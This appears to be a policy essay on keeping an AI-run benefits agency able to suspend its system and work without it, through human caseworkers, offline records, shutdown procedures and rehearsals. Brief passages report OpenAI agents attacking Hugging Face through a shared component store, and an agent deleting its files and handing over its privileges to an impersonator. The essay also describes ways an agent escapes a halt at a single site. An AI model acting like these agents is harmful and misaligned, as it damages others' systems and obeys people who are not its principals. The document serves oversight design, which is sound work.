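*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people lose AI help without warning. In the second experiment, which corrected a flaw in how the first excluded participants, people worked through fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more on their own. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. People who said they had mainly asked it for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, but they had chosen to use it that way, so the AI may not explain the whole gap. The participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake who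 spent a quarter of an hour on fractions, so the results are weak evidence of how staff in a benefits office would perform after three years of using AI.

A manager can't tell from staff's normal output how well they would work without the AI system. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles and found that their results with AI overestimated what they later achieved alone by 0.22 correct answers a minute, on a rate of about 3.4. The office therefore has to measure its caseworkers' performance with the system off.

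A rehearsal should measure staff's judgement as well as their speed. Research by Casner and colleagues, cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), found that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual flying skills better than the thinking skills that flying requires. A caseworker may likewise remember how to fill in the assessment form but no longer notice when a payslip looks wrong. Shutting down the system does not bring the skill back, and *AI Debris* (2026) warns that an organisation may then be short of skilled staff, practical knowledge and confidence in human decisions.

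The simplest protection is for staff to practise regularly without the system. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) proposes that organisations build in rules for when an AI system should withhold its help, for example when it is very uncertain. An office could use the same mechanism to send caseworkers a random selection of claims without the system's assessment. The selection should be random because staff who see only the claims that are difficult for the system will get out of practice with ordinary ones.

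Caseworkers also need records they can read. A contractual right to the data is not enough if the export is in numerical codes that only the provider's software can interpret. Perez recommends that institutions keep copies of essential records offline, where the agent cannot access them, and test whether they can restore them. For a benefits office, each copy should show in plain text what the claimant reported, what evidence supports it, what the office last decided and why.

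### An invented example: a queue of 60,000

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 30,000 claims a week. It keeps 120 caseworkers, who can each decide 25 claims a day, or 15,000 between them in a five-day week. Matching the system would take 240 caseworkers. If the agency shuts the system down for four weeks, 60,000 claims will be left undecided, or 72,000 if the caseworkers are out of practice and manage only 20 a day each.

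The statutory deadline keeps running all this time. Suppose it is seven days and the caseworkers take claims in the order they arrive. After four weeks the system restarts at its old pace, and the caseworkers keep working beside it. The queue then takes another four weeks to clear. People who claimed halfway through the shutdown wait the longest, two weeks, and about 120,000 claims miss the deadline.

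The revocation clauses drafted earlier double every time limit during a suspension, which would give the agency the two weeks it needs. But the queue outlasts the suspension, so the longer limit has to continue until the agency clears the queue. If the agency revokes the system's authority permanently, no extension is enough, because the queue grows by 15,000 claims a week until the agency finds another way to decide them.

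The agency has four main ways to cope, each requiring different powers.

| Remedy | Result after four weeks | Main drawback | What the delegation instrument must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional payment | 60,000 undecided claims, but claimants have money | Some money goes to people who are not entitled | Power and funds to pay before deciding, and a rule on recovery |
| Triage | 60,000 undecided claims, none of them urgent | Other claimants wait much longer | A definition of "urgent" and a longer deadline for the rest |
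| Reserve staff | No queue, if 120 more people can start at once | Standing cost | A protected budget and power to authorise staff from other offices |
| Simpler rule-based system | 24,000 undecided claims | Another system to maintain and test | Advance approval and a list of decisions it may make |

Provisional payment works fastest. Over the eight weeks until the queue clears, claimants wait a combined 240,000 weeks. At $150 a week, the agency would pay out $36 million, most of which it would have owed anyway. If one claimant in five turns out not to be entitled, $7.2 million of that goes to the wrong people. The instrument must state that a provisional payment is not a decision on the claim, or a claimant may argue that the agency has already accepted it.

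Triage doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose 12,000 of each week's claimants have no other income and the caseworkers decide their claims first. That leaves time for only 3,000 of the other 18,000 claims, and the longest wait in this second group rises to more than three weeks. The doubled deadline of 14 days is too short for this group, so an agency that plans to use triage needs a separate limit for claims that can wait.

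The rule-based system would apply fixed rules that anyone can read, such as awarding the standard amount to a single person with one employer and a stable wage. In the table, it decides half of the claims and leaves the difficult half to the caseworkers, who manage 15 a day instead of 25 and fall behind by 6,000 a week. This remedy conflicts with the earlier clause that lets only human officials decide claims during a suspension, so the instrument must exempt a named program that the approving body has already tested. The program should also work from separate data, since a fault in shared data would affect both systems.

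A sensible combination would use provisional payments for hardship, triage for order, and a simple program that may grant claims but not refuse them:

> During a suspension, and until it has cleared the resulting queue, the Agency has seven days to decide a claim from a person with no other income and 28 days to decide any other claim. It must pay the standard weekly amount to anyone who has waited seven days. This payment is not a decision on the claim, and the Agency may recover it only from a person who knowingly gave false information.

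> During a suspension, the Fallback Program may grant a claim that meets the conditions in Schedule 5. It may not refuse a claim.

> The Agency must at all times be able to decide 15,000 claims a week without the System. It may not spend the money set aside for this on anything else.

The last clause follows Perez's proposal that institutions such as hospitals, banks and utilities be required to maintain a defined minimum service during an AI-related interruption. A minimum costs much less than normal service, and regulators can set it separately for each sector. The budget needs protection because reserve capacity looks like waste in every year without a shutdown. For a US federal agency, Congress would also have to appropriate money for the provisional payments.

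### Six places to halt an agent

A fallback is not enough if the AI system is still acting somewhere. An AI agent consists of a model that produces text and an ordinary program that turns the text into actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. The two usually run on different firms' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, but halting it at any one of them does not fully stop it.

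| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | The program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The deployer | The program may retry, use another tool or find another route |
| The program's server | The deployer or a cloud company | Someone may start the program again elsewhere |
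| The model's servers | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with requests to other services already sent |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who may buy chips, not how owners run them |
| The power supply | A utility or data centre | A sudden cut may corrupt the logs, and effects elsewhere remain |

The list is incomplete. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a shared store of software components, which Perez counts as another place to intervene. None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey provides for halting an agent at several sites at once, and none of those in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply.

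Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done elsewhere. Suppose the benefits agency uses an agent that also sends letters and schedules payments. On the morning of the shutdown, 8,000 letters are at the printing firm, a week of payments is with the bank, and a debt collector has a list of people who supposedly owe money. The agency has to contact all three. As a partial remedy, Perez suggests a delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect. If the bank held unusual payments for a day and the collector could not act on a new debt for two weeks, the agency would have time to withdraw mistaken instructions.

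The order of the steps also matters. The agency should first copy the logs and cancel the agent's permission to pay people or contact them, then stop the program, recall the work in progress and close its account with the model's provider. In an emergency it may have to cancel the permissions before copying the logs. It should cut the power only if everything else fails.

Each firm also has to know that the order is genuine. In one case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Each firm should therefore check the order through a channel the agent cannot use, and no agent should be able to decide whether a stop order is valid.

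### What a safe state means

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state. Chemical plants show why the definition matters. Closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the explosion that operators are trying to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a set order.

A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped, as a train did in Quebec in 2013. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* reports that on the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, just over seven miles away. The engineer set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, and left the lead locomotive running, which supplied air to a separate set of air brakes.

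Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, and a test to prove it. The engineer ran the test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the hand brakes falsely appeared to be enough. The train had seven hand brakes on, but without the air brakes it needed at least 17 and possibly as many as 26.

That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. They discussed the train with a traffic controller and with a railway employee who had no background in operating locomotives, and then left. With no locomotive supplying air, the pressure slowly leaked away. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

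The firefighters had unknowingly switched off something that was holding the train in place. The same could happen to a suspended AI system. Suppose the benefits agency stops its agent from paying people by having a second program hold the payment queue. Two weeks later a technician who is tidying up switches off the second program, and the bank receives 10,000 faulty payments. A system is in a safe state only if it stays harmless when other things fail or other people act reasonably. For the agency, the definition might be:

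> The System is in a safe state when (a) it cannot make a decision, move money or send a message; (b) the Agency has cancelled or taken over every action in progress; (c) the Agency holds complete logs that the System cannot change; (d) people already receiving benefits continue to receive them; and (e) all this remains true if a power supply, network, supplier or other program fails.

The brake test also suggests that rehearsals can mislead. If caseworkers can still see the system's assessments or phone the provider for help during a rehearsal, they may appear to manage without the system when they can't.

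### How to rehearse a shutdown

At least once a year, the agency should both stop the whole system for a few hours on a Sunday and run one district by hand for a week. The Sunday shutdown tests the technical controls without delaying many claims, and the week by hand tests whether caseworkers can process claims without the system. If the district handles a tenth of all claims, it should get only 12 of the 120 caseworkers, because a test using the whole staff wouldn't show whether the agency could run every district by hand at once.

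1. **Issue a mock revocation.** The auditor chooses a date that the staff do not know in advance. The director signs a revocation notice marked "exercise", together with a real suspension. (A real revocation would leave the agency needing new authority to restart.) The notice goes to everyone who would receive a real one, including the provider, the bank and the printing firm.
2. **Time each step.** The auditor records when the director signs, when each recipient reads the notice, when each credential stops working and when the last action ends. A lawyer checks separately that the director still has the power to revoke, that the contract still permits an immediate stop and that the address for notices is correct.
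3. **Confirm that every site has stopped.** A message on a screen is not enough. Staff submit dummy claims, try the old credentials, and ask the bank and printer whether anything has arrived. The model's provider cannot halt servers that other customers use, so it blocks the agency's account instead. The auditor also sends a false order to restart, to see whether anyone obeys it.
4. **Run on the fallback.** Caseworkers decide real claims from the offline records, without the system, other AI tools or help from the provider. The system may assess the same claims out of their sight, so that the auditor can compare the results later. Anyone at risk of hardship receives a provisional payment.
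5. **Restart only on stated evidence.** The agency accounts for every interrupted action, tests the version it intends to restart and obtains two signatures. It then returns a tenth of the claims to the system before returning the rest.

After a real shutdown, the evidence for restarting should also show that the danger has gone, but the agency need not understand everything that went wrong. After two battery incidents in January 2013, US regulators grounded the Boeing 787. Perez notes that they let the planes fly again once operators had modified the battery by an approved method, without requiring the accident investigation to be finished first.

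The agency should decide in advance what counts as failure, because afterwards it will be tempted to call a bad result a useful lesson. Any of these should count:

- Nobody with the power to sign responds within an hour.
- A firm that controls one of the sites does not confirm the stop within an hour of the notice.
- The system makes a decision, payment or contact after the confirmed stop.
- Anyone obeys the false order.
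- A caseworker cannot read a file without the provider's software.
- The 12 caseworkers decide fewer than 1,500 claims in the week, or make more errors than the agency's published limit.
- A claimant with no other income waits more than seven days for money.
- The agency ends the exercise early because it can't cope, or restarts without the evidence.

The auditor should still be able to end an exercise that is hurting people.

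Claimants also need to know what is happening. In 2013 an electrical fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but they saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In the same way, claimants who hear nothing from the agency may apply twice or phone in large numbers, which takes caseworkers away from claims. A text message on the first day saying when to expect money would prevent some of this.

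Much the same thing happened at another Underground station ten years later. Perez reports that investigators thought that failing to apply the lessons of Holland Park may have been an underlying factor. After a failed rehearsal, the agency should therefore have 60 days to fix the problem and repeat the part that went wrong. A second failure should count against renewing the system's authority, but the first should not, because punishing it would encourage managers to make the exercise easy.

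### What a reserve is worth

At $80,000 a year each, 120 extra full-time caseworkers would cost the agency $9.6 million a year. Suppose each week a claimant waits does $100 of harm. The 240,000 weeks of waiting that follow a four-week shutdown would then do $24 million of harm, so the extra staff are worth their cost only if the chance of such a shutdown is above 40 per cent a year.

A part-time reserve is much easier to justify. The agency could train 120 people from other departments and have them decide claims one day a month, at a cost of about $500,000 a year in working time. A 2 per cent annual chance of a shutdown would justify the expense if they prevented all the waiting, but the chance would have to be 4 per cent if they were slower and prevented only half of it. The calculation leaves out the loss to their own departments, which would be without them for a month during a shutdown.

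A fallback also affects how readily officials will suspend the system. The housing-benefit office's threshold for suspension, a 10 per cent chance of a fault, was based on the assumption that a needless suspension would do much less harm than a missed fault. If the office had no fallback, and a needless suspension did as much harm as a missed fault, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. A working fallback therefore protects claimants even in a year when nobody switches the system off, because officials can act on weaker evidence.

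The regular caseworkers need practice too. If each of the 120 spends one day a week deciding ordinary claims without the system's assessment, together they decide 3,000 claims a week. This takes the equivalent of 24 full-time posts, or about $1.9 million a year. Their decisions also give the board the comparison between people and the system that it needs at each renewal.

Caseworkers may make more mistakes than the system. If they get 5 per cent of claims wrong and the system gets 3 per cent wrong, this practice adds 60 wrong decisions a week. The agency can reduce that number by showing caseworkers the system's assessment after they have decided, and having a colleague review any disagreement before the decision goes out. If the gap in error rates widens, the agency should practise on fewer claims, though it would then be less ready for a shutdown.

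Private firms may have a commercial reason to maintain fallback skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites an economic model by Bauer in which experts who keep their fallback skills and are liable for mistakes can signal their competence to customers. A benefits agency has no competitors, so it needs a legal duty to maintain those skills.

Where people can't do the work themselves, as on a power grid, the fallback has to be another machine, perhaps a simpler controller or an earlier version of the system. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends connecting to models through an interface that lets a firm change providers. This helps if one provider fails, but two providers' models may share a weakness, and an emergency order might cover both. The operator should therefore also rehearse with the simpler controller, long enough to find out how much of the service it can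 sustain.
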